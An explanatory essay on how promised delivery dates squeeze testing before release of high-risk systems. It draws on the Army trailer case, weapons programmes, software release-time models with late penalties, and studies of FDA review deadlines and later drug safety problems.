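# How delivery commitments to partners and customers affect testing before high-risk systems are released

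## What is being decided when a system is released before its tests are finished?

A release decision is the decision to hand a system to users, customers or partners, or to begin operating it. Developers of aircraft, weapons, spacecraft, medicines and AI models normally base that decision on tests. By then, many have also made a delivery commitment, a promise to someone outside the organisation that the system will arrive by a certain date. If testing runs late, or testers find a fault near the end, someone has to decide whether to postpone delivery or release the system before the remaining tests are finished.

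A system released before its tests are finished has usually passed many of them already, so the argument is about which tests are missing and how much they matter. An Army cargo trailer is a good example because it has few parts and its faults are easy to picture.

### The trailer and its tests

In October 1993 the US Army ordered 7,563 trailers for the Humvee, its light truck. According to *Army Purchased Truck Trailers That Cannot Be Used as Planned* (1999), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, the order set a fixed price and five years of production, with the first 12 trailers due for testing within 150 days. The Army had not tested the design. It expected to need only small changes to an existing trailer because its market survey had found that existing trailers met 92 percent of the requirements, a figure based on the manufacturers' own statements. Before the first trailer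 existed, the Army had committed to concurrency, which means producing or fielding a system while it is still being developed and tested.

The 12 trailers came four to six months late, and their axles and brakes wore too fast. The contractor fitted a stronger axle and modified the brake. Whether the trailer was now good enough depended on whether it was being verified or validated. Verification means checking that a system matches its specification, which NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* describes as proof that the product meets each "shall" statement in the requirements. For the heavier trailer, those requirements included carrying at least 2,500 pounds. Validation means testing that a system does what its users need, safely, in the conditions of real use.

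The trailer passed verification because the Army concluded that it met its contract, but it did badly on validation. In July 1995 the Army's Operational Evaluation Command reviewed the production test data and found that the trailer could crack the rear cross member of the truck towing it. The command rated the trailer effective but not suitable, and advised the Army to find and correct the cause before full fielding. The programme office disagreed because only three trucks had been damaged, which it did not consider a major problem.

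Gary Gaussoin, president of the subcontractor that built the trailers, said in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Silver Eagle Clears Air Over Army Contract* (1999) that they had "passed test after test over a period of years", and that the drawbar, the arm that couples trailer to truck, broke only in tests beyond the original requirements. GAO reported that, by the Army's own analysis, the drawbar had no margin of safety under a full load and bent when the trailer went over a bump. But if Gaussoin is right, the requirements were less demanding than the terrain the trailer had to cross, and no amount of testing against them would have revealed that.

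The U.S. Code defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users. Engineers use developmental testing to check whether a system meets the technical specifications in the contract. The 1995 assessment fell somewhere between the two, since operational testers made the judgement but worked from production test data.

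Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *46.101 Definitions*, part of the US government's purchasing rules, acceptance is the legal act by which an authorised official takes ownership of goods for the government. Acceptance criteria are the results a system must achieve before the customer accepts and pays for it. On 23 December 1996 the Army told the contractor that the trailers had completed their tests and that it would accept every trailer built to the same design. From then on the Army paid for repairs. By late 1999 the repairs had come to $640 per trailer and $250 per heavy truck, and there was still no solution for the brake or the lighter truck.

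A buyer can accept a system without releasing it to users, as the Army eventually did here. The Army issued the first 740 trailers to Reserve and National Guard units without correcting the damage to the trucks. In November 1997 a drawbar broke while engineers were testing reinforcements to the truck, and in March 1998 the Army ordered units to stop using almost all the trailers. It kept accepting new ones but put them straight into storage, where some 6,550 trailers ended up.

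A waiver is formal permission to proceed when a requirement has not been met. NASA's software guidance requires documented authorisation from a designated technical authority, who must consider the effects on health and safety, and it does not allow permanent waivers. The Army took a less formal route with the trailer's brake. Testers still had doubts about wear after the contractor's changes, but the Army accepted a warranty on the brake instead of asking for another modification. The warranty settles who pays for a worn part but does not protect a driver whose brake has worn out.

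### Whose date?

The buyer set the 150 days in the trailer contract. GAO mainly criticized the Army for committing to five years of production before anyone had shown that the design worked, and did not blame that clause alone. The Army also declared the tests complete four days before a renegotiated contract took effect, when the contractor was more than a year behind. GAO gives both dates without claiming that one caused the other, and cause is often hard to establish in such cases.

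Delivery dates set outside the developing organisation have four main sources. One is a government's pledge to deliver a weapon to an ally by a given year. The government pays no daily fine if the weapon is late, but the ally may have planned its defences around it, and the minister who made the pledge may have little contact with anyone who reads test reports.

A partner may also have scheduled factory work, training or the retirement of old equipment around the delivery. Something like this happened on a small scale with the trailers. Units had to turn in their old trailers before they received new ones, so when the Army stopped use of the new trailers, the units could not simply go back to the old ones. The programme office wanted to refit those 740 trailers first, before it had a solution for the brake.

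A commercial contract may set a charge for late delivery. Under the standard US clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.211-11 Liquidated Damages* (2000), the contractor pays a fixed sum for each calendar day of delay instead of actual damages. Managers therefore know in advance what another week of testing would cost, and can weigh that against the risk of releasing without it.

The fourth source is a buyer's rule on when a product must be available. A January 2026 memorandum from the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, requires its AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release. The memorandum makes this "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition", as quoted in Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Because the 30 days start at public release,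 the rule limits the time for integration and for any tests the department wants to run itself, but it does not fix the developer's release date. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the memorandum also lists test and evaluation among the areas in which the department wants to eliminate "blockers".

Two other pressures can look much the same to a tester with three weeks left, but they are not delivery commitments. A rival's launch can make a developer hurry even when nobody has promised anything. Management can also set its own deadline. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in its report on the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia, described intense schedule pressure from an "artificial requirement" to deliver Node 2, a module of the International Space Station, by a certain date. Elsewhere in the report, it called completing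 Node 2 a management goal.

Evidence on schedule pressure often groups different sources of pressure together. NASA's *Unrealistic software schedules*, a checklist of risks for software managers, lists "business or external pressure" as a single cause, with fixed launch dates as the example. That is adequate for a checklist but less useful to anyone who wants to know what to change, because management can move a date it set itself, a contract date can move only if the customer agrees, and nobody can grant an extension when the pressure comes from a rival.

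### Five responses to late testing

When testing will not finish by the date, the people in charge have five options, which they can combine.

1. They can move the date. The Army planned an initial version of THAAD, a missile for shooting down ballistic missiles, in just under five years. According to GAO's *A More Constructive Test Approach Is Key to Better Weapon System Outcomes* (2000), it took over eight, after a run of failed flight tests.
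2. They can cut tests. THAAD's managers had tried this first: to meet an early fielding date they reduced the testing of components and of the assembled system on the ground, and overruled testers who objected.
3. They can loosen the pass mark. The trailer office did so in effect when it decided that three damaged trucks were too few to matter.
4. They can deliver less, meaning fewer units or fewer functions, with the tests complete for whatever they do deliver. (The trailer order shrank too, but because the Army cut the funding.)
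5. They can deliver with restrictions. The Army's plan for the 740 trailers was a new drawbar, more frequent inspections and a limit of 10 miles per hour across country, half the speed in the requirements. Partners in the F-35 fighter programme also received aircraft with restrictions on their use.

For some of these deliveries, the Federal Acquisition Regulation provides for conditional acceptance, which lets the government take goods that are incomplete or do not conform to the contract, provided that the contractor corrects or completes them by a specified date. Staged release is a broader term for delivering a system with functions switched off, uses restricted or access limited until it passes further tests.

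Cutting tests and loosening the pass mark are the hardest of the five for outsiders to detect, because the system arrives on the promised day and its maker can truthfully say that it passed its tests.

### Why the test period shrinks

Testers can't test a complete system until it is built, so when the delivery date is fixed, every delay in design or manufacture shortens the time for testing. Suppose a developer plans 18 months of design and building followed by six months of tests. If design and building take three months longer than planned, an overrun of one sixth, the testers lose half their time.

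The Air Force did not move the start of production for the F-22 fighter when flight testing fell behind. It had planned 1,400 hours of flight testing before production. GAO reports that testing started two years late and that pilots had flown only 200 hours when production began. By then the Air Force had extended development by nearly four years, but the extra time did not lead to more testing before production. Any fault found in the remaining hours would have to be corrected on aircraft already on the production line.

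Skipping work at earlier stages makes this worse. GAO distinguishes three levels of product maturity: the components work individually, work together in a controlled setting, and work together in a realistic one. Many THAAD components, including the seeker that finds the target, went to flight tests without a ground test and later contributed to failures in the air. Flights meant to test the missile in realistic conditions revealed faults that laboratory tests could have caught. Managers also had a reason to put off tests, since a Pentagon programme can lose its funding after a bad result in a key test.

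Boeing built a laboratory for its 777 airliner that ran all the main components together in simulated flight, and the company cut changes, errors and rework by more than 60 percent compared with an earlier programme. GAO chose Boeing and the other firms it visited because they were known for good results, so they show what a developer can achieve but are weak evidence of what most commercial developers do.

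### What zero failures in a short test can show

Suppose the testers run fewer trials than planned and every one goes well. A simple calculation shows how much they still do not know. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record one time in twenty:

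p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If no failures occur in n trials, the upper 95 percent confidence bound on the failure rate is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no major injuries to blood vessels. Applied to the published series, it gave upper bounds ranging from 4 to 120 injuries per 1,000 operations. The bounds varied this much because some series were too small to show much about the risk.

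| Trials, all without failure | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate | Chance of such a record if the true rate is 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 22% | 89% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 55% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | practically nil |

A manager who stops at 60 trials instead of 300 leaves the system unchanged, but the results are then compatible with a failure rate of nearly 5 percent, where the full programme would have brought that figure down to about 1 percent. The right-hand column shows the chance of missing a fault that occurs once in a hundred trials, which is more than 50 percent after 60 trials and only 5 percent after 300. Twelve trials, one for each trailer in the Army's first batch, would have shown very little even if all had gone well.

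The likely failure rate may be far lower than the bound. Testers may have good reason to think so, such as long experience with a similar system. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, discusses how to include such prior knowledge in the estimate.

The calculation also rests on assumptions, which O'Reilly's textbook *Statistics for Business* lists as independent trials, only two possible outcomes, and a constant probability of failure. Someone must also be able to recognise a failure. For example, a cracked cross member will not be counted if nobody looks under the truck. For the same reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers to ask how thorough the detection methods were before interpreting a count of zero.

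Trailer tests easily violate these assumptions. Three hundred runs with one trailer are not independent, because metal fatigue builds up from run to run. The probability of failure also changes with the ground. Suppose that 30 of the 300 clean runs were on rough ground, but half of all trips in service will be. Those 30 runs give an upper bound of nearly 10 percent for the failure rate on rough ground. Even if the trailer never fails on a road, its failure rate in service could then be close to 5 percent, about the upper bound that 60 clean runs would give. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how people who work on drug safety apply the rule to separate groups of patients, for example by age or sex.

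The count of clean trials is informative only if the conditions of use resemble the conditions of the test. An adversary is a worse problem than rough ground because an enemy gunner or a computer intruder looks for the conditions in which the system fails and then repeats them. A weakness that random trials would hit once in 10,000 attempts can cause a failure every time for somebody who has found it. *Realistic Operational Conditions Guidance 3.0*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), therefore calls for typical operators, test articles representative of production, an adequate representation of the threat, and cyber security testing. A programme that drops its simulated attacks to save a month may still complete all 300 of its ordinary trials, but the 1 percent bound will not apply to the system under attack.

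## How does a promised date change the calculation of when to release?

Testers find most faults early and fewer each week after that, while each week of testing costs about the same. At some point, another week costs more than it saves. Software reliability researchers have worked out a formula for that point. Adding a charge for late delivery to the formula shows how far a promised date moves the release.

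### The best date when nobody is waiting

In 1980 Okumoto and Goel derived the release time that minimises a program's total expected cost, according to Chang's *A Sequential Software Release Policy* (2004). Yamada and Osaki give the full derivation in *Optimal Release Problems Based on Software Reliability Growth Models* (1989).

Suppose the number of faults in a program is a when testing begins, and testers find them at a rate proportional to the number still there. By week T they will have found, on average, a(1 − e^(−bT)) faults, where b is roughly the share of the remaining faults that they find each week. Yamada and Osaki assume that repairs introduce no new faults.

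The developer pays c1 for each fault it fixes before release, c2 for each fault that users run into afterwards, and c3 for each week of testing. If users eventually run into every fault the testers missed, the expected cost of releasing in week T is

C(T) = c1·a(1 − e^(−bT)) + c2·a·e^(−bT) + c3·T.

Another week of testing pays for itself as long as the faults found in it save more than c3. In week T testers are finding ab·e^(−bT) faults a week, and each one saves c2 − c1. The best moment to stop is when the saving has fallen to the cost:

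ab(c2 − c1)e^(−bT) = c3, so T = (1/b) ln[ab(c2 − c1)/c3].

Suppose a program has 100 faults, and testers find about a tenth of the remaining faults each week (b = 0.1). A fault left in at release costs the developer $50,000 more than one fixed beforehand, and a week of testing costs $10,000. The expression in square brackets is then 50, and its logarithm is 3.9. Dividing by b gives 39, so the developer should release after about 39 weeks, with about 2 faults left. By then testers find one fault every five weeks, so another week of testing would save an average of $10,000, which is the same as it costs.

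Yamada and Osaki show that if a remaining fault costs the developer very little, the cheapest course is to release without testing. In the example, this happens when a remaining fault adds no more than 1 to the cost.

### Adding the promised date

Yamada and co-authors added a scheduled delivery date to the release calculation in 1984. Chang reports that they treated two cases, a fixed date and an uncertain one. In later work, the developer pays in proportion to the delay, as in *Optimal Release Policies of Software System with Scheduled Delivery Time* (1986) and Tanaka, Yamada and Ichimori's *Optimal Software Testing-Effort Allocation Policies Based on Optimal Release Problem with Delivery-Delay* (1995). The US government's standard late-delivery clause has the same form, with a fixed sum for each day of delay. Other penalties may grow faster, and *On the costs and profit of software defect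 prediction* (2019) describes the general case as any charge that rises with the length of the delay.

Call the promised week D and the weekly penalty p (a sum of money here, no longer a probability). Up to week D another week of testing costs c3, and after it c3 + p. That gives three possible results:

- If the formula without a penalty gives a week before D, the promise makes no difference.
- If the formula gives a week after D even with c3 + p in place of c3, the developer delivers in that later week and pays.
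- If D lies between the two answers, the developer releases exactly on the promised date.

Now suppose the developer in the example has promised delivery in week 20, with a penalty of 90 for each week of delay. The formula gives week 39 without the penalty and week 16 with it (c3 + p = 100). Week 20 lies between them, so the developer releases then, with about 13.5 faults left. Another week of testing would find 1.3 of them and save about 65, which is more than the 10 that the testing costs but less than the 100 that testing and the penalty cost together.

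Releasing in week 20 is the right decision for the developer. Excluding the 100 repairs it must pay for either way, releasing then costs it about 880, while waiting until week 39 would cost about 2,210, including 1,720 in penalties.

Any weekly penalty above about 58 leads to release in week 20, so a customer who asks for 90 gets the program no sooner than one who asks for 60. With a penalty of 40, the customer would wait three weeks longer and get a program with 10 faults.

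If an overrun in design delays the start of testing by three weeks, about 18 faults are left at delivery. If testing starts five weeks late, the developer tests for 16 weeks, pays the penalty for delivering one week late and leaves 20 faults. A penalty of 90 cannot reduce testing below 16 weeks, but a larger one could. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) allows the cost of missing a delivery plan to be counted as part of the cost of testing, and concludes that if delay is costly enough, the cheapest policy is not to test at all.

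### When other people bear the harm

In the formula, c2 is the cost of a remaining fault to the developer. It includes harm to users or bystanders only if that harm costs the developer money, through a repair bill, a lawsuit or a lost sale. Suppose the full extra cost of each remaining fault is 500, of which the developer bears 50 and other people bear 450. The table compares this developer with one that bears the full 500.

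| Developer's extra cost per remaining fault | Release without a penalty | Release with a penalty of 90 a week after week 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | Week 39, 2 faults left | Week 20, 13.5 faults left |
| 500 | Week 62, 0.2 faults left | Week 39, 2 faults left |

The developer that bears the whole cost pays 19 weeks of penalties and releases in week 39. This is still earlier than it would release without a penalty, but few faults are left to find by then, so the penalty adds only 1.8 to the number remaining. For the developer that bears a tenth of the cost, the penalty adds 11.5 faults and raises the expected loss to other people from 900 to about 6,100.

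More generally, a penalty for lateness does the most damage when others bear the harm. When a developer delivers late and pays the penalty, the penalty adds p/[b(c2 − c1)] faults, so halving the developer's share of the harm doubles the number of extra faults. If that share is so small that the developer delivers on time, the promised date limits the damage, as it did in week 20.

The penalty can still be reasonable. If the customer really loses 90 for each week it waits, releasing in week 39 minimizes everyone's combined costs. The developer releases too early because it pays the full cost of lateness but only a tenth of the cost of faults.

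A customer who will also suffer from the faults can correct this by asking for a smaller penalty. When the people at risk are patients or residents under a flight path, neither party to the contract has much reason to do so. Acceptance can also shift the cost of faults to the customer. Once the Army had accepted its trailers, it paid for repairs, so a fault found after acceptance cost the contractor much less than one found before. And no company can lose more than it owns, so even a developer liable for all the damage would bear only part of the cost of a very large disaster.

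Inside a company, the person who decides whether to run one more test may face a similar imbalance. Robert Austin of Harvard Business School modelled developers who weigh a product's quality against the damage a missed deadline would do to their careers. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) recounts his example of a manufacturer whose developers, trying to install software in a new plant on time, took a shortcut that shut the plant. Austin also argued that more pressure can sometimes improve quality. This could happen, for example, if managers set dates so tight that everyone expects to miss them, because missing one would then do little harm to a career. His model cannot establish whether deadlines have measurably worsened release decisions, which would require statistics.

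### Where the formula breaks down

A developer has to estimate a and b, and optimism about either means releasing with more faults than expected. If testers find 5 percent of the remaining faults each week instead of 10, release in week 39 leaves 14 faults and release in week 20 leaves 37. The curve has some support. Tandem Computers (1996) compared nine models of how testing uncovers faults and found the simple exponential one the most stable and the best at prediction. But Tandem got credible results only when it measured testing by computer running time rather than calendar time, so the weeks in the example are a fair measure only if testers do about the same amount of work in each.

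The formula also treats all faults as equal. Yoo, Lee and Park (2011), in *Determination of Optimal Software Release Time Based on Number of Errors*, separate major errors from minor ones and continue testing until testers have found and corrected a set number of major ones. That helps when major errors are common enough to count. Suppose instead that one fault in a hundred would cost 100,000. Such faults would add 1,000 to the average cost of a fault, twenty times the 50 in the example, but testers may well not have found one by week 20. The decision may then be whether to release at all. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* notes that the best solution tends towards not using the system if fixing a fault after release costs very much compared with the system's usefulness.

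A customer can protect itself against some of this by setting a minimum reliability. Yamada and Osaki add such a requirement to the model: the developer must test until the chance of running for a given time without failure reaches a target, even if releasing earlier would cost less. If users run into faults at the same rate as testers, the program in the example has a 28 percent chance of running for its first week without failure if released in week 20, and an 83 percent chance if released in week 39. A target of 90 percent would require 45 weeks of testing. The developer would then owe 25 weeks of penalties, unless the contract suspends them while tests continue, and could not avoid the tests by paying. The 1986 paper on scheduled delivery combines a lateness penalty with a reliability requirement.

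All these corrections favour more testing. Counting the benefit to users of early delivery, which the calculation omits, would favour less testing, because a patient who needs a medicine now may be better off with a drug whose rarer side effects nobody has yet measured. *Optimal Software Development*, a study of how to divide effort between building and debugging, finds that a developer facing strong competition may also do better to release early with more errors than late with fewer.

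### The value of waiting for a result

The formula lets a developer choose a release date before testing starts, but what testers learn during testing should change the date. Chang works out a rule for this. The developer first sets a waiting period and releases the system if the period passes without a failure. If a failure comes sooner, the developer fixes the fault, revises its estimate of the failure rate and sets a new period.

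Chang tried the rule on failure records from a real software system. With one set of costs, the developer released after the fifty-second failure. When testing time cost ten times as much, the developer released after the sixth. The penalty in the worked example also raises the weekly cost of testing tenfold, from 10 to 100, so this comparison gives an idea of how much evidence a developer may give up once it is late.

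To keep the mathematics manageable, Chang sets each waiting period as if nobody would observe anything afterwards. This leaves out part of the reason to wait, since a test result may change the decision. Suppose that in week 20 the testers see a one in ten chance of a serious flaw that would cost 5,000 after release but 500 to fix beforehand. A two-week test would show whether the flaw exists, at a cost of 100 a week including the penalty. Releasing at once has an expected cost of 500. Testing first has an expected cost of 250, made up of 200 for the test and a one in ten chance of a 500 repair. The test is worth running, and would be as long as the chance of a flaw was above about 4 percent.

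Either of two changes to the example would reverse the answer. If the developer bore only 500 of the 5,000, releasing at once would cost it 50, and it would have no financial reason to wait. If it could limit the damage to 1,000 by withdrawing the system at the first sign of trouble, releasing at once would cost 100, and it would make sense to release and watch closely. Waiting is worth most when nobody can undo the release, as with a rocket after lift-off.

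A test also has no value for the decision if its result cannot stop the delivery. A manager who has already decided to deliver whatever the result would be paying 200 only to learn what will go wrong.

### Why overcommitted projects keep falling behind

Most developers have several projects under way and move people to whichever is due next, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that each project has its own testers. In *Why Firefighting Is Never Enough*, Black and Repenning studied the effects of this practice using system dynamics, a method of simulating how backlogs of work and the people assigned to them affect each other over time.

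Black spent three months in 1998 at a manufacturer in the American Midwest that launched new products every year and hardly ever moved a launch. One interviewee explained that time, staff and money could not change, and that "quality is the default variable that moves". The launch date was fixed by industry custom rather than by a customer's contract, but it constrained engineers in much the same way.

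In the simulation, each year's product has 750 parts, and engineers have two years to design, test and correct them. Engineers work first on the product closest to launch. A part designed in the final year is three times as likely to contain an error as one designed the year before. With a normal workload, nearly every part is free of errors at launch.

Black and Repenning then increased the workload for a single year. The simulated company could absorb an increase of less than 40 percent. After a larger increase, quality fell and settled permanently about 15 percent below its old level, even though the workload returned to normal the next year. While finishing the overloaded product, engineers had neglected the next one, which entered its final year with most of its parts still to design. They designed those parts late, made more errors and spent the year correcting them, and so neglected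 the product after that. An excessive commitment can therefore lower quality for later customers, an effect that a calculation for a single project leaves out.

More testing near the launch did not free the company from the trap. Black and Repenning moved the first full prototype, which exposes faults in all the designed parts at once, to various points between 52 and 20 weeks before launch. The company fell into the trap every time, because each fault found late drew more engineers away from the next product. Correcting only the most important fifth of the late faults did not remove the trap either. The company did eventually recover when engineers tested only after all other work was done, but quality fell much further first. Black and Repenning do not recommend this policy, which would be indefensible for a system that can kill people.

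Postponing parts worked far better. Six months before launch, the simulated company moved every part it had not yet designed to the following year's product. Quality held up even after large overloads, though customers received fewer of the promised parts on time. Black and Repenning assumed that postponing a part cost nothing and that no part depended on another, so a real company should expect a smaller benefit. Staff at the manufacturer had already seen the company postpone a troubled project after assigning the next year's engineers, so nobody was free to work on it when it came up again.

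## Do deadlines measurably lead to worse release decisions?

Measuring the effect of deadlines requires many similar decisions, some made close to a deadline and some not, and a record of how each one turned out. Weapons and spacecraft are too few and too varied to allow this comparison. The best evidence comes from new medicines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the release decision, because companies cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until it approves the drug. The FDA has worked to deadlines since 1992, and public records cover the warnings and withdrawals that follow its approvals.

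### The review clock

In the two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained that it took too long to review drugs it eventually approved. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies would pay fees that the FDA could spend on more staff, and in return the FDA would review nine out of ten drugs by a deadline, which was 12 months for standard drugs and six for priority drugs. Priority drugs are those that improve significantly on existing treatments or treat a condition that has no satisfactory therapy. A 1997 law cut the standard deadline to ten months. If the agency missed its targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in funding for its reviewers.

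The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA approved drugs. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug that was still waiting, relative to a common baseline. These are their estimates for standard drugs:

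| Rule in force | Month 10 | Month 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No deadline | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 12-month deadline | 0.4 | 11.7 |
| 10-month deadline | 7.8 | 3.8 |

When the deadline moved from month 12 to month 10, the peak in approvals moved with it, very likely because of the new deadline. Priority drugs followed the same pattern. Their approval rate in the sixth month was eight times the rate in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped to a twelfth of the peak.

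A rush of approvals before a deadline does not show that the approvals were bad, because reviewers might be making in month 10 the same decisions they would otherwise have made in month 11.

### The 2008 study and the FDA's reply

In an earlier paper, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared the later safety records of drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before the deadline ("deadline drugs") with those of drugs it approved at any other time. Deadline drugs had 5.5 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons (95 percent interval 1.3 to 27.8) and 4.4 times the odds of later getting a black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label (95 percent interval 1.2 to 20.5).

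Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. For rare events, an odds ratio of 5.5 means roughly 5.5 times the risk. The interval gives the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data. Both intervals exclude 1, the ratio that would mean no difference, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the study is much weaker evidence for the size of the difference than for its existence, because the data fit a 30 percent increase in the odds of withdrawal about as well as a 28-fold increase.

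The intervals are so wide because withdrawals are rare. Suppose that companies withdraw 5 of 88 deadline drugs and 3 of 226 others. The odds ratio is 4.5, with an interval from 1.05 to 19, which just excludes 1. If correcting one wrong date moves a withdrawn drug from the deadline group to the other, the odds ratio falls to 2.7, with an interval from 0.7 to 11, and the result is no longer statistically significant.

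The FDA's objections concerned errors of this kind. It said its own database had different approval times from Carpenter's. Janet Woodcock, its head of drug evaluation, also denied that deadlines affected safety, saying, "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready" (KFF Health News, *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*). Nardinelli and colleagues then set out the agency's case in a letter to the journal.

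The FDA also published the data behind its reply. For standard drugs under the ten-month rule, it counted approvals in months 9 and 10 as deadline approvals, but noted that these windows did not necessarily match its goal for an individual application. Some drugs counted as deadline approvals may therefore not have been approved close to their own deadlines, which would make any difference between the groups harder to detect.

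Carpenter acknowledged the mistakes and published a correction, but said the FDA's records contained errors too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The next table shows the share of drugs that later received a black-box warning or left the market for safety reasons, based on figures in Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*.

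| Version of the data | Deadline drugs | Other drugs | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 14% | 3% | 4.7 |
| Corrected, 1993–2005 | 15% | 5% | 3.0 |
| Corrected and extended through 2007 | 20% | 9.7% | 2.1 |

The gap between deadline drugs and the others is 10 or 11 percentage points in all three versions. The ratio of the two rates fell by more than half because the rate among the other drugs tripled. The corrected data therefore still show a difference, but not the fivefold one in the original headlines. The corrected figures for 1993–2005 equal about 13 of 88 deadline drugs and 11 of 226 others. Those counts give an odds ratio of about 3.4, with an interval of roughly 1.5 to 8, without adjusting for other differences between the drugs.

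### Hard cases

A drug may still be under review two months before its deadline because the reviewers have doubts about it. Drugs approved close to their deadlines would then cause more problems than others even if the deadlines did not affect anyone's judgement.

The 2012 study partly addressed this. Carpenter and colleagues analysed 337 drugs submitted from 1993 onwards, adjusting for the disease, the year, priority status, the number of drugs already available for the disease and the company's earlier approvals. They also used matching, comparing each deadline drug with drugs that were similar in these respects and excluding those with no close match. Matching can remove only recorded differences, so it can't account for doubts that a reviewer kept private.

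Carpenter and colleagues also compared deadline drugs with drugs approved at a comparable point in the review before 1992, when no deadline was approaching. Hard cases would have taken a long time in those years too, so this comparison better accounts for the difficulty of the cases, and it supported the main result. Better detection of side effects in later years could explain part of the difference, although Carpenter and colleagues thought the effect was too stark for that explanation.

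In the main analysis, deadline drugs had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The published standard errors imply intervals of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the size of the effect on withdrawals remained very uncertain even with the longer sample. Deadline drugs also had about 1.7 times as many safety alerts. Companies were somewhat more likely to stop selling a dosage form of a deadline drug, but that difference was not statistically significant.

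The FDA's deadline can cut short the deliberation at the end of a review, when the agency consults advisory committees of outside experts and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about having too little time for both steps. The deadline does not shorten the trials under review, because the company has already run them.

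Carpenter and colleagues looked for signs of hurried deliberation in drugs approved between 1986 and 2006. Drugs reviewed under the deadline rules were significantly less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs reviewed without them. Among drugs with a deadline, those approved just before it were less likely than the rest to have had a committee review, but this result was statistically significant in only one of two models. The evidence for hurried deliberation is therefore only suggestive.

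A missed committee meeting could matter even when approval was the right decision, because committees also discuss the label, which tells doctors about a drug's dangers and who should not take it. Committees discussed the label at each of 26 meetings on new drugs in 2008, and only two of those discussions were cursory. Some of the later black-box warnings may therefore have corrected a hasty label on a drug that deserved approval.

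### Later studies disagree

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli of the FDA also disputed the 2012 results. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they argued that the study left out obvious confounding variables and used data with several clear errors. When they cleaned the data and added variables they considered plausible, the relationship between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

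Two teams published studies in 2017 with samples of almost the same size and opposite results. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) used the FDA's internal records on 219 drugs. By July 2016, 11 had been withdrawn for safety problems and 30 had received a boxed warning after approval. Neither the timing of approval within the review nor the size of the clinical trials predicted either outcome. Priority drugs were about 3.5 times as likely as others to receive a later boxed warning. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the FDA officials noted that such drugs treat more serious conditions, for which doctors can accept more risk.

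Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Drugs approved near the deadline made up 23.6 percent of the sample (Healio, 2017). Their rate of later safety events was 1.9 times that of the other drugs (confidence interval 1.2 to 3.1).

The two results do not necessarily conflict, because Schick and Miller's team could easily have missed an effect of the size that Downing's team reported. Downing's team also counted safety communications, which brought their total to 123 events, whereas Schick and Miller's team had at most 41 drugs with a withdrawal or a new warning. If about a quarter of the 219 drugs in Schick and Miller's sample were near-deadline approvals, their odds of a problem would have had to be about 2.2 times those of the other drugs for the difference to be statistically significant.

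Downing's team also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of safety events of other drugs, so a fast review is evidently not dangerous in itself. Reviewers probably finish quickly when the evidence is clear, so the drugs still under review near the deadline include more of the doubtful ones. Drugs approved near the deadline may therefore have more safety problems because they were harder cases, rather than because the deadline rushed the decision. None of these studies can rule that out, because drugs were not assigned to deadlines at random.

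It seems more likely than not that deadline drugs carry a moderately higher risk, closer to double than to five times that of other drugs, based on the later figures. It is less certain how much of the increase the deadline causes. All these studies also measure safety mainly by later actions of regulators and companies, such as adding a warning, which reflect injuries only indirectly.

### Lateness shows at once and harm shows later

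Carpenter and colleagues explain why an agency that cares about its reputation for safety might still risk a poor approval to meet a deadline. A missed deadline is easy to see and quickly brings a certain, measurable cut in funding, whereas the damage from a poor approval is uncertain and hard to measure, develops over years, and may never come to light.

In Downing's sample, the median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years. The FDA received the application for the painkiller Bextra on 16 January 2001 and approved it on 16 November, exactly at the ten-month deadline. The drug left the market in April 2005, less than three and a half years after approval. This does not show that the deadline did any harm, since the FDA approved many other drugs at ten months without such trouble. But an official accountable for meeting the deadline would have been judged on it in 2001,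 more than three years before anyone could have counted the approval as a mistake.

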